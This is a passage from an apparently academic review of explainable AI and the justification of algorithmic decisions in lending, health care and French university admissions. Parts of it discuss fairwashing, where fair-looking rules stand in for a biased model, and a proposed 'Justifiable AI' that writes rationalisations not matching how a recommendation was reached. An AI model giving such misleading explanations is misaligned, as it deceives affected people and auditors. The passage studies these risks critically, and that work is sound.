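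*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that SHAP can mislead even on a model small enough to check by hand. The model has two yes-or-no features. If the first is "yes", the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For a case with two yeses the output is 1, and only a change to the first feature can alter it, but SHAP gives the first feature a contribution of 0 and the second 0.25. Revealing the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel out when SHAP averages them. Anyone who took the 0 to mean that the first feature made no difference would be wrong, although a defender of SHAP can say that it correctly measured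 shifts from the average.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result about what a person can rule out about a model's other predictions after receiving an explanation of one. It proves that for decision trees (models that sort cases by a series of splits) of unlimited depth, SHAP rules out nothing. The SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, so a deep enough tree can treat any finite sample of other people in any way without changing those values. Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. One may show that 1,200 euros and a clean year would have secured the loan, but a complicated model could still refuse at 1,250 euros. The proofs concern the worst case, and the same methods become informative once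 the recipient knows that the tree is shallow or that the model's outputs change smoothly. The explanations are therefore most dependable for models that are already fairly simple.

Experiments suggest that reliability varies considerably between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked SHAP and LIME on groups of models that predict about equally well. On a test of faithfulness, both methods had a violation rate of 6% for Californian house prices, but for wine quality the rate was 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used data on credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest variables kept similar SHAP rankings from model to model, while the rankings of other variables varied widely. If a refusal letter lists the top four reasons, the fourth may therefore be rather arbitrary even when the first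 is dependable.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure faithfulness either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing which reasons to give refused applicants. It groups related features into factors and reports those with the largest contributions. Different criteria can favour different refusal letters, so a bank that calls its letter faithful should name the criterion it used, just as it should name the standard when it calls a decision justified.

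Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read, so that the model is its own explanation. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In Rudin's experience, simple models usually match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as in a credit file. Babic and colleagues answer that simple models are hard to build for images and text, and that an equally accurate one may not exist. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the approach to text by training models to be interpretable. The reasoning that ordinary language models write out can also misrepresent how they reach their answers. These difficulties give a bank little reason to use a black box to score a few dozen well-understood facts about a borrower.

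Others think that critics ask too much of explanations. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* argues that a simple account of a complex model has to leave things out, and that different methods describe different aspects of the model. Zerilli thinks people can often judge whether a decision is justified from an explanation that tracks the system's behaviour and has roughly the form of everyday talk about beliefs and desires, even if it doesn't describe the inner workings. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to know how the bank treats similar borrowers, but not for someone who wants to know whether COMPAS used race. A formula that includes race might track the COMPAS scores quite well even if the tool didn't use race.

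### When the explanation is complete and the verdict open

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm used to select patients for an extra-care programme. It compares the health of patients who had the same score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large US hospital. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

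The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well, with about equal accuracy for Black and white patients. The problem was that its developers had used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. The health system spent about 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

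A perfectly faithful SHAP sum for one of these patients would have listed inputs such as past diagnoses and bills, all of which look reasonable in a medical score. A fuller account of how the algorithm was developed would have included a useful clue, the choice to predict cost. But to evaluate the algorithm, the researchers also needed separate data on patients' health and the judgement that extra care should go to the sickest patients rather than the most expensive ones.

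A complete explanation can also fall short when a model relies on relationships that make no sense to people. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes this problem from that of models people cannot understand. Suppose the bank published a one-page formula that added 0.05 to the score of anyone who applied on a Tuesday. Every applicant could follow the rule, and it might predict default, but nobody would know whether it captured something relevant, served as a proxy for some group of people, or came from a quirk of the data. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document the choices behind a model so that others can ask why it has those rules.

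### Right answers on wrong grounds

In the hospital study, the problem was visible in the outcomes, but a model can also give the right answer nearly every time without having learned the rule that makes it right. Bench-Capon (1993) showed this in *Neural networks and open texture*, using an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions, on age, contributions, marriage to the patient, presence in the country, savings, and distance from the hospital. The distance rule worked in opposite directions for inpatients and outpatients. Each made-up claimant had 64 attributes, 52 of them irrelevant. Networks trained on 2,400 such cases classified about 99% of new ones correctly, but they had not learned all six conditions.

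High scores of this kind are possible because most people who fail one condition also fail another. Suppose each of the six conditions fails half the time, independently of the rest. A claimant can then be ineligible in 63 equally likely ways, and distance is the sole problem in only one of them. A network that ignored distance would misclassify just 1 in 63 ineligible claimants, but that would include everyone who was ineligible only because of distance.

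Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) returned to the benefit in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They built test sets that each isolated a single condition, and networks with excellent overall scores did much worse on these. Training on cases designed to fail only one condition helped. The method requires knowing the correct rules in advance, as one does with a statute but not with creditworthiness. Still, the results count against the view that good test scores make transparency unnecessary.

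Ribeiro and colleagues found the same fault in a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. Its accuracy was about 94% on test messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy fell to 57%. Training it without many of these accidental clues lowered its accuracy on the test messages to 89% but raised it to 69% on the web pages.

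### Grounds for doubt

As the message-sorting case shows, explanations can contribute to justification by exposing a reason to doubt a decision or the system behind it. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested this with 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed the students ten of its predictions. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing explanations that highlighted the background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

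Decision subjects can use explanations in the same way. An applicant who learns that two defaults raised the score can reply that the defaults belong to somebody else. The law student whose counterfactual includes a change of race learns that the prediction depends on race, which is a strong reason to challenge it.

More often, though, the explanation gives the person little basis for contesting the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, in which people change their circumstances to get a better result, from contesting a decision as wrong. It concludes that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited use for contesting. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how algorithmic decisions go wrong and reaches a similar conclusion, because the information that would reveal an error is often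 too complex for a counterfactual or of a kind that counterfactuals can't provide. For example, an applicant who hears that 1,200 euros a month would have been enough knows what to aim for but has no argument that the bank was wrong to require it.

An explanation that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the decision was sound. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how a company can pair a biased model with a harmless substitute, so that the explanation method examines only the substitute. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* argues that nobody can fool every method all the time. That helps an auditor who can run several methods, but not an applicant who has only one letter. Explanations can also miss bias when nobody is being deceptive. The hospital algorithm never used race, so even an accurate list of its inputs would not have named race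 as a factor.

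## What a legal, moral or social justification must contain

To justify refusing the loan applicant, the bank has to name a standard, state the facts of the case, show that the standard supports refusal on those facts, and answer the best objection. Courts do much the same in their judgments when they state a rule, find the facts and apply the rule to them. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin added conditions of rebuttal, because most practical arguments hold only if no exception applies.

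For the loan applicant, a justification might read as follows. (The check on illness and its result are invented.)

> We do not lend when a loan is likely to do the borrower more harm than good, and we set that limit at a 60% risk of default. You have a stable job, but you earn 900 euros a month and have defaulted twice recently. About 80 in 100 past borrowers with your score defaulted, which puts you above our limit. You told us that you missed those payments because of a short illness and have paid on time since. We looked at past borrowers with your income and the same history, and about 70 in 100 of them defaulted on a new loan, so we have not changed our decision.

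The applicant can dispute any part of this, starting with the standard. Let *H* be the harm of a default, *B* the benefit of a repaid loan, and *p* the probability of default. The expected harm exceeds the expected benefit when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. The two are equal at the bank's cut-off of 0.60 only if *B* is 1.5 times *H*, so the bank is assuming that ratio. Someone who thinks the cut-off should be 0.85 is claiming that *B* is almost six times *H*. The bank could hardly defend 0.60 on grounds of profit. If it earns 100 euros on a repaid loan and loses 500 on a default, it loses money on average once the risk of default passes 100/600, or about 17%.

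The facts may also be wrong. The model's base value of 0.40 suggested that its developers had added extra defaulters to the training data. If 40 in 100 training records were defaults but only 10 in 100 real borrowers default, an uncorrected score of 0.80 corresponds to a real risk of 0.40. The bank would have refused someone who met its own standard.

Even with a good standard and true facts, the bank can apply the standard wrongly. If one of the two defaults was a disputed 30-euro phone bill, the record may be accurate, but the bank has little reason to treat that bill like an unpaid loan under a policy meant to keep people out of unaffordable debt.

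*Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds authority to the list, since a decision needs someone with the power to make it. It points out that nobody can contest a rule, input or authority that the decision-maker never recorded. Some people interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, wanted to know who was in charge and whom to contact. The study counts this as part of "normative explainability, or justifiability", as distinct from understanding the technical workings.

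Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish the question of why an act is right overall from the deeper question of why some fact counts in its favour. The fact that patients are dying explains why someone should donate to Doctors Without Borders. Explaining why that fact is a reason to donate takes a moral theory, perhaps one about good consequences or human dignity, and people who hold either theory can agree about the donation. Similarly, the bank and the applicant can agree that the risk of default matters without agreeing on why.

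Knoks and Slavkovik also note that one act can be legally right, serve the agent's own interests and still be morally wrong. A legal justification shows that the law permits or requires a decision, a moral one shows that the decision treats people as they ought to be treated, and a social one shows that it fits norms people in that setting share. According to the sociologists Boltanski and Thévenot, whose work Tajouri and colleagues summarise, these norms vary with the setting, so people appeal to profit in a market, to efficiency in industry and to democratic principles in civic life. A bank is therefore unlikely to convince anyone if it answers a complaint about fairness with a figure about efficiency.

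A reason can be persuasive even when most of the argument is missing. The company that rejected every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood said it was supporting the local economy. That aim is respectable, and the applicants' addresses may all have been correct. But the aim doesn't support the filter if the company also rejected applicants from equally close neighbourhoods, and the company has no answer to the objection that address is a proxy for wealth or ethnicity. A good account of justification should explain what is wrong with this reason.

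### The rule, the system and the single refusal

In its letter, the bank defends one refusal, but that refusal depends on a rule (the cut-off of 0.60) and on the bank's choice to score people with a model. The refusal, the rule and the use of a model each need justifying, because any of them can fail on its own. The hospital programme meant to help the sickest patients had a good rule but a bad model. Even when both are good, a bank isn't justified in refusing an applicant because someone else with the same name defaulted.

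To defend using a model, the bank has to compare it with alternatives such as a loan officer's judgement or a short formula. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* divides the defence into an epistemic part, which shows that the model is reliable, and a moral part, which covers matters such as fairness and legitimacy. Reliability depends on the model's overall track record. Few borrowers could check that record themselves, so experts have to, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. The paper argues that an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair or illegitimate too. A model can also predict reliably but measure the wrong thing, as the hospital's did. The moral part depends on who is using the model. A public agency has to show that it is using its power legitimately, while applicants to a private employer might want to know that the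 employer's filter works equally well for different groups and protects their privacy.

The same paper reserves the word "justification" for the use of a model as a whole and treats a dispute about one decision as a matter of contestability. On this account, developers and institutions must show that the model is reliable, but the decision subject has to find the error in a particular decision. The paper notes that Dishaw (2025) instead thinks a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Dishaw's view fits the loan case better, because an applicant could accept everything the bank says about its model and still reasonably ask whether the bank was right to refuse them.

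Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, try to get from the system to the single decision. They want anyone who uses an algorithm to publish four things:

- the goals it serves and the moral limits on them (value transparency)
- how the developers turned these into something measurable (translation transparency)
- how well the system does on those measures, and how they tested it (performance transparency)
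- proof that it applies the same rules to everyone (consistency transparency)

Loi and colleagues call this design publicity, and it doesn't require anyone to follow the model's inner workings. Their example is a stadium that considers using face recognition to keep terrorists out. The goals are to prevent an attack, treat visitors fairly and avoid too much disruption. The vendor might turn these goals into a design by counting an admitted terrorist as no worse than an innocent fan turned away, training the system for overall accuracy, and requiring equal error rates across race and gender groups. Once these choices are public, security experts can object that admitting a terrorist is far worse, and that with one terrorist among 50,000 spectators, a system that let everyone in would be 99.998% accurate. Others could question that definition of fairness, or how the database of terrorists'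 faces was compiled.

Loi and colleagues then borrow an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls: if institutions are just and officials apply their rules consistently, the results are just, whatever they turn out to be. They argue that if an algorithm is well justified and an institution uses it consistently, each decision that follows from it is also justified, even when the prediction is mistaken. For example, about 20 of every 100 applicants who score 0.80 would have repaid, and the bank can't tell which.

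One of those 20 might accept the system as a whole and still ask the bank to make an exception. Loi and colleagues reply with the example of a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery. If the person running the lottery recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment without a draw, everyone else receives less than equal respect. If everyone who wanted an exception got one, the lottery would no longer determine who gets the treatment.

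A bank that applied its rule consistently has a good answer to an applicant who was merely unlucky. But consistency doesn't justify refusing an applicant whose file contains someone else's defaults, because the bank applied its rule to the wrong person's record. It also doesn't rule out an exception for documented illness, which would be open to everyone in that position. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, evidence that a decision misjudged the actual outcome gives the strongest grounds for overturning it. So a consistent procedure seems to justify a refusal until such evidence turns up.

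Consistency alone would not stop the hiring company, because a filter based on home addresses can be perfectly consistent, as Loi and colleagues note. Publishing the translation would do more, because everyone could then see that "local" meant one affluent neighbourhood. Loi and colleagues also require the published goals to be the real reasons for using the system, but outsiders may find that hard to check.

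### Whose standard counts

Henin and Le Métayer argue that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decision systems legitimate, and that people must also be able to demand a justification and contest the result. As Tajouri and colleagues report their view, an explanation is descriptive and intrinsic because it conveys knowledge about the system. A justification is normative and extrinsic because calling an outcome good requires referring to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm.

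The Algocate framework lets users question a decision system and receive answers tailored to their case. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the approach with a loan applicant whose debts exceed 45% of income. The lender says its policy, based on national consumer credit rules, forbids loans above that level. The applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender answers that it must treat all applicants alike and that the rule exists to prevent excessive debt.

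The lender has cited an outside norm as its standard, but its last answer doesn't address the applicant's objection. The applicant wants the lender to apply the rule to the right income, not to make an exception. Someone with monthly debts of 500 euros and an income of 1,000 is at 50%, but at an income of 1,250 the figure is 40% and the rule no longer prevents the loan.

An outside norm can also be bad, since laws have required serious injustices. And the hiring company might say that supporting the local economy is a norm its whole town accepts. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks which norms a decision-maker may fairly appeal to. On Binns's definition, an accountable institution must justify its conduct to someone and may face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. But the institution and the decision subject may hold different standards.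 Accountability becomes a formality if the institution's standards always take priority, but if the decision subject's always do, a single person with unusual views can object to even the most accurate and ethically careful system.

Binns argues that a justification should meet the standard of public reason, an idea from political philosophy. It requires those who impose rules on others to defend them by principles that all reasonable people could accept, such as equality of opportunity, rather than by a contested doctrine such as a religion. Binns extends this requirement to claims about evidence. For example, being a woman may correlate with responsible driving without causing it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a correlation alone is a fair basis for treating drivers differently. An institution that relies on such a correlation should be ready to defend that choice too.

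Public reason also limits what decision subjects can complain about. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of a certain religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from the data used by its scoring system. Tenants who lose their advantage may be unhappy, but they cannot appeal to any principle that others should accept. So a decision can be justified even if the person it affects never agrees.

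Public reason is incomplete as a test, because Binns leaves open which principles reasonable people share. It also does little against the hiring company's stated reason, since people of different beliefs can accept the aim of supporting a local economy. It would exclude the hidden reason, a preference for wealthier or less ethnically diverse applicants, if anyone could establish that this was the reason. Public reason is a test of the standard, but the company's argument fails at a later step, where the standard is supposed to support the filter.

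A more modest approach is to hold institutions to their own standards. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* recommends this because most disputes never reach a court and end in negotiation between the person and the decision-maker. If the bank says it wants to protect people from debts they cannot afford, an applicant who needs the loan to pay off a more expensive one can argue that the refusal defeats that purpose. But this approach does not help people challenge an institution that faithfully follows a bad principle.

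### Being justified and being accepted

Unlike Henin and Le Métayer, Tajouri and colleagues don't think a justification has to refer to an external norm, and they see it as an attempt to win the recipient's agreement by argument. The second idea comes from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that arguments succeed by gaining the reasoned agreement of an audience and that no argument binds everyone by itself. Tajouri and colleagues also turn the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's typology of ways to act and give reasons into four models, each with one version for explanation and another for justification.

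| Model | What the explanation gives | What the justification argues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system reached its result | The system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that shaped the design | The result complies with a norm, whether or not the designers had it in mind |
| Expressive | The designers' actual motives and values | The decision reflects values that the recipient shares |
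| Communicative | A dialogue that helps the recipient understand the system | A dialogue that shows the recipient that the decision is legitimate |

The norm-oriented row shows how much a justification can differ from an explanation. If a bank set its cut-off to protect profits and the cut-off also happens to satisfy a consumer protection rule, the bank can cite the rule in its justification but not in its explanation. Tajouri and colleagues favour the communicative model when the two sides have different interests, because it lets each side answer the other's arguments.

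Tajouri and colleagues are ambiguous about how much agreement a justification requires. They say a decision must be justified in the eyes of its recipients, but also that the reasons need only be ones a reasonable person could accept. If actual agreement were enough, the hiring company would have justified its filter to every rejected applicant who believed the story about the local economy. Tajouri and colleagues don't want that result. They warn that a justification may be strategic, giving reasons chosen to please instead of the true ones, and use the address filter as their example. But to explain why the applicants were wrong to be convinced, Tajouri and colleagues need some standard besides the applicants' agreement, and that is close to the external norm they said a justification could do without.

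Babic and colleagues argue that even unanimous agreement cannot make a practice right, since slavery in America was wrong however many people supported it. For the same reason, they doubt that surveys of public opinion can settle what an algorithm ought to do. They also acknowledge that institutions can use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism, which they consider a poor reason to offer one.

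On one account, a system is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. In an example used to illustrate this, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, then discover that they have refused Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be sound if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the doctors had more trouble detecting illness in Black patients. The doctors could switch to treating the poorest patients first, which might even out the totals. But changing the rule halfway through would be objectionable in another way, and they would at least owe everyone an explanation for the change.

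This approach quickly resolves the case of the address filter, since anyone can look at who gets the jobs and who loses them, whatever the company says about its aims. It helps less in closer cases. Babic and colleagues deliberately leave open how to weigh a fair process against a fair outcome, and they expect the answer to vary by context and industry, so two careful people could apply their test to the bank's cut-off and disagree.

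Acceptance is a poor measure of a justification's quality, though it still matters in practice because people who see no good reason for a decision are more likely to resent or appeal it. Kolářová and Schmude point out that people need to know the rationale for a decision to contest it. A letter that states the bank's standard clearly enough for the applicant to find the flaw is more useful than a soothing one.

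### French university admissions

Legal, moral and social standards diverge in Tajouri and colleagues' case study of Parcoursup, the national platform for first-year university places in France. French universities had traditionally admitted everyone who passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. An earlier platform often resorted to lotteries to choose between equally good applicants to crowded subjects such as medicine, law and psychology. A lottery among equals is arguably fair, but in December 2017 France's highest administrative court stressed that this one had no legal basis. Parcoursup replaced the old platform under a law of March 2018.

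Parcoursup builds on the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a procedure for matching two groups. It aims for a stable result, in which no student and course would both prefer each other to what they have. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) explains that in matching and similar systems, justifying an outcome usually means showing that it satisfies accepted social norms such as fairness or efficiency. A rejected student could be told, for instance, that every place went to someone the course had ranked higher, apart from places reserved for students on social scholarships. But the student will then want to know what justified the ranking. Universities set their own criteria, which can differ between departments, and some rank applicants by hand while others use local algorithms.

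Meeting a formal norm may not be enough to justify a decision. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues describe three housemates with a total rent of 3 dollars. Each wants a different room, values it at 3 dollars, and has no use for the other two. If one housemate pays all 3 dollars and the others pay nothing, the result is "envy-free", meaning that nobody would rather have another's room at its price. The one who pays gains nothing overall, but would also gain nothing from a free room they have no use for. Charging everyone 1 dollar is also envy-free and looks much fairer. So the housemate who pays everything would still have a good objection after seeing a proof that the split is envy-free.

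The designers of Parcoursup maintain that it complies with the 2018 law and with data protection rules. According to Tajouri and colleagues, most rejected applicants don't dispute this but appeal to a social norm of merit, on which a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. Some universities object instead that selection disadvantages students from poorer backgrounds. This is a moral objection based on equal access, and admitting more of the students with the best grades would not address it. The same admissions decision can therefore be lawful but seem unjustified both to people who believe in merit and to people who think universities should not select at all.

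Applicants made 23,000 appeals to the regional education authorities in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023. Others write to course heads or university presidents, and one department may receive 500 to 1,000 such requests a year. Universities often send standardised replies that their legal and academic staff have prepared in advance. The head of one psychology department said that relying on grades instead of motivation was "more practical and more protective" for the teaching staff. This may well explain the reliance on grades, but a rejected student has little reason to accept it as a justification.

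Admissions to master's courses, which use a separate platform, raise a more serious problem. Regulations forbid selection by grades, but the director of one law programme said that grades were used in practice. The platform records that a rejected applicant reached a "satisfactory level", while those admitted were "excellent". If the director is right, the process fails the legal standard too, and the recorded assessment hides how the university chose.

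Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the existing attempts to justify rejections largely fail, and they recommend a real exchange of arguments between universities and applicants. The case study cannot show that this would work, because it relies on other people's research, especially Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie's book *Contester Parcoursup* (2024). It does not test whether a fuller reply or a dialogue would make the result seem more legitimate to applicants. Overworked departments would also struggle to hold hundreds of such conversations.

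The number of appeals is weak evidence about justification as well. Several hundred thousand people use Parcoursup each year, and some may appeal just to get another chance at a place. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair, but that doesn't establish that they were right. When a course has more excellent applicants than places, it has to reject some of them however good its reasons are. Parcoursup also uses a matching procedure that anyone can study and criteria that people chose. Much of the opacity comes from universities that don't say how they select, so the case offers little guidance on justifying the output of a model that nobody can follow.

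## Whether a decision can be justified without knowing how it was reached

A bank can defend refusing the loan applicant by citing the low income, the two defaults and the repayment records of similar borrowers, without knowing how its model calculated the 0.80. Some philosophers conclude that institutions using black boxes should aim for justifiability and stop asking for transparency. A decision or system is justifiable if there are good normative reasons for it that people can grasp, and transparent if people can inspect its inner workings.

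### The case for replacing transparency

The argument covers systems that recommend a decision to a person, who can accept or reject it. It runs as follows:

1. A decision is correct if it meets the standards that apply in its setting. The facts about the case that make it the right decision are its correct-making features. For a medical treatment, one such feature is how well the likely result fits the patient's priorities.
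2. To understand why a decision is correct, a person has to grasp those features.
3. Even reliable models rarely work from the correct-making features themselves. They use proxies that correlate with them.
4. Opening up a model shows which proxies it used and how it combined them, but not what they stand for or whether the correct-making features are present.
5. So knowing a model's workings doesn't show that its output is correct. A justification can show this, because it states the correct-making features directly.
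6. People also want transparency so that they can detect unfair treatment, plan ahead, challenge decisions and know whom to trust. Justifications serve these aims at least as well.
7. A justifiable system therefore has no need to be transparent too.

The hospital algorithm that used cost instead of medical need is a good example of the claim about proxies. Most of the dispute is about whether justifications serve the other aims.

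A case called Chemo shows how knowledge of a model's workings could mislead. Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but probably with mouth ulcers and a loss of appetite. Food matters a great deal in his culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. Palliative care would suit him better, though he doesn't see this clearly, and his doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. A decision-support system recommends palliative care, partly on the basis of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates with his preferences and susceptibility to side effects.

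Susan would learn from an accurate explanation that ethnicity had influenced the recommendation, and she might reject good advice as a result. A justification would remind her how much Dave cares about food, which her own notes imply but she overlooked. Hearing only that the system is very reliable would help her less. She has gone over her reasoning and found no mistake, so she can't tell whether she has missed something or the system has made one of its rare errors.

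The example works partly because Dave can confirm the justification's claims. Suppose another patient from the same ethnic group cares little about food and wants every extra month of life. The system might recommend palliative care for him too, and a justification that attributed Dave's priorities to him would be false. He could correct it if asked, but Susan would be more likely to ask if she knew that the system had relied on his ethnicity.

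The defenders of this argument imagine a system, Justifiable AI, that would write the justifications. One model would make the recommendation, and a second, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, would argue that it was right. They accept that the result is a rationalisation, since it need not match how the first model reached its output, but they think it has force whenever it gives genuine reasons. They also accept that people may be persuaded by bad arguments, but reply that people find it easier to spot errors in someone else's reasoning than to reason soundly alone, and that a model defending a mistake will usually have to get a fact or an inference wrong. This is less reassuring when the flaw is an omission. A letter to the loan applicant could leave out the stable job and still contain only true statements, and a reader would have to know about the job to notice the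 omission.

Babic and colleagues also put justification ahead of explanation, but they doubt that anyone should automate it. They argue that a developer can train a model only on descriptive facts, which can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. The disagreement is small if a hospital chooses the principle and a model only drafts an argument that applies it, but much larger if the model may also choose the principle, because it could then pick whichever one supports the recommendation.

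### Good reasons that hide bad ones

The argument's defenders raise one danger themselves in a case called Bank Loan. Sam, a Black man, has a credit score of 680, on a scale where higher is better. The bank's system recommends refusing him a loan, and the justification is that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. For white applicants in a similar position, the threshold is in practice about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if it applied to everyone, since banks can reasonably differ over how much risk to take. The banker sees one sensible justification at a time, agrees with each, and doesn't notice that the threshold depends on race.

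They agree that this is unjust but deny that transparency is the remedy. An explanation of why Sam was refused wouldn't reveal how the system treats white applicants, so someone would have to compare many decisions anyway. They also think that finding race in the model wouldn't by itself show that the procedure is unfair. Past injustice has left some groups with less wealth and different investments, so a model may predict repayment more accurately if it uses race or a proxy for it, without overestimating the risk for any group. They call such a model procedurally fair, though its results may still be unjust. They propose auditing the justifications for consistency instead. If the bank refuses Sam at 680 and lends to a similar white applicant at 680, it can't be applying the same threshold to both.

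An institution could pass that audit by giving everyone the same misleading account. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) examined how well a fair-looking set of rules could stand in for a biased model. It measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' chances of getting a particular prediction. For a model that used US census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, the difference between men and women was 0.13, or 13 percentage points. A short list of readable rules agreed with the model for 90.8% of the people concerned but had a difference of only 0.058. For a model that predicted reoffending in Florida, the researchers found rules that cut the difference between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, although these matched only 74.8% of the model's predictions.

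Accounts of single decisions were even easier to make look fair. The census model had given an unfavourable prediction to 2,634 women whose cases showed clear signs of unequal treatment among similar people. For each woman, the researchers found rules that gave the same prediction but showed no unfairness among people similar to her. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later found that misleading explanations can also fit people they were not built for, which makes them harder to detect. The paper also proposed a way to measure the risk.

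An audit that only compares stated reasons with one another could miss this unfairness, because reasons taken from a single list of rules will be consistent. The census rules disagreed with the model about 9.2% of people, and the unfairness missing from the rules has to come from those cases. An auditor could find them by comparing every decision with the published rules, but a woman who saw only her own result would not have enough information to do so.

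In another case, Fair Bank Loan, even that comparison would reveal nothing. Shyam, an Indian man, also has a score of 680. A banker working without AI refuses him because the bank requires 700, and records show that it applies this standard to everyone. In a second version, the banker uses an AI system whose justifications always cite 700 but which actually requires 710 from Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has a score between 700 and 710. The defenders of justifiability say the decisions are still fair, because the banker applies the same standard for the same reasons as before. If an Indian applicant with 705 did apply, the justification would have to give either the true score, which the banker would see was high enough, or a false one, which the banker could check against the file.

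The argument's defenders may well be right about the past decisions, since the stated rule supports every one of them. But the system will recommend refusing the next Indian applicant who scores 705, and that person's only protection is an attentive banker. Anyone with access to the system could discover the hidden threshold now by entering an invented Indian applicant with a score of 705. The defenders could accept this test as an external check, because it doesn't require opening up the model. But it would also produce an explanation, because it would show what the system responds to. Their argument is therefore much stronger against the demand to see a model's inner workings than against the demand for a true account of its behaviour.

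Babic and colleagues argue that understanding an algorithm is not enough to make people trust it. They imagine a simple, readable algorithm for organ donation that weighs all the right factors but also cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People who understood it would trust it less. But patients who couldn't see the rule would go on trusting an algorithm that didn't deserve it, which seems a good reason to let someone inspect it.

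### When the process is part of the standard

Even if correctness depends on the facts of the case, those facts can include how the decision was reached. Suppose a bank's standard forbids refusing anyone because of ethnicity. Whether the bank was right to refuse Sam then depends partly on its actual reason, so a justification under that standard has to include an explanation.

In Babic and colleagues' main example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need kidneys. Fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The algorithm ranks all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57 and asks why. Babic and colleagues think a SHAP or LIME explanation would give him no morally useful reason. A justification would compare his need, his chances of a successful transplant and the years of healthy life he could expect with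 those of the other patients. It might also rule out any use of race, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's position.

The hospital could try to justify the ranking in at least two ways. It could cite a rule of treating the sickest first, which Babic and colleagues discuss for a flu outbreak and which would also put the white patients ahead. Or it could say that it drew lots. Babic and colleagues accept that a random process might justify an unequal result, although they think it would ordinarily be a wrong way to allocate organs. But a lottery can justify Tom's position only if the hospital held one. He would have good reason to doubt that, because only about 1 in 10²⁹ random orders would put all fifty white patients first. The hospital could answer him only with a true account of how it produced the ranking. The sickest-first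 rule doesn't need such an account in the same way, but if the hospital can see the list before choosing between that rule and one based on expected years of life, it can defend almost any order.

Defenders of justifiability reply that the human decision-maker's process matters, not the algorithm's. When no AI is involved, people ask whether the stated grounds were reasonable, whether the decision-maker applied them consistently, and whether the decisions followed from them. They don't try to read the decision-maker's mind. Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison with appeal courts, which mostly review a judge's stated reasons, although courts sometimes look for the real reasons behind a pretext.

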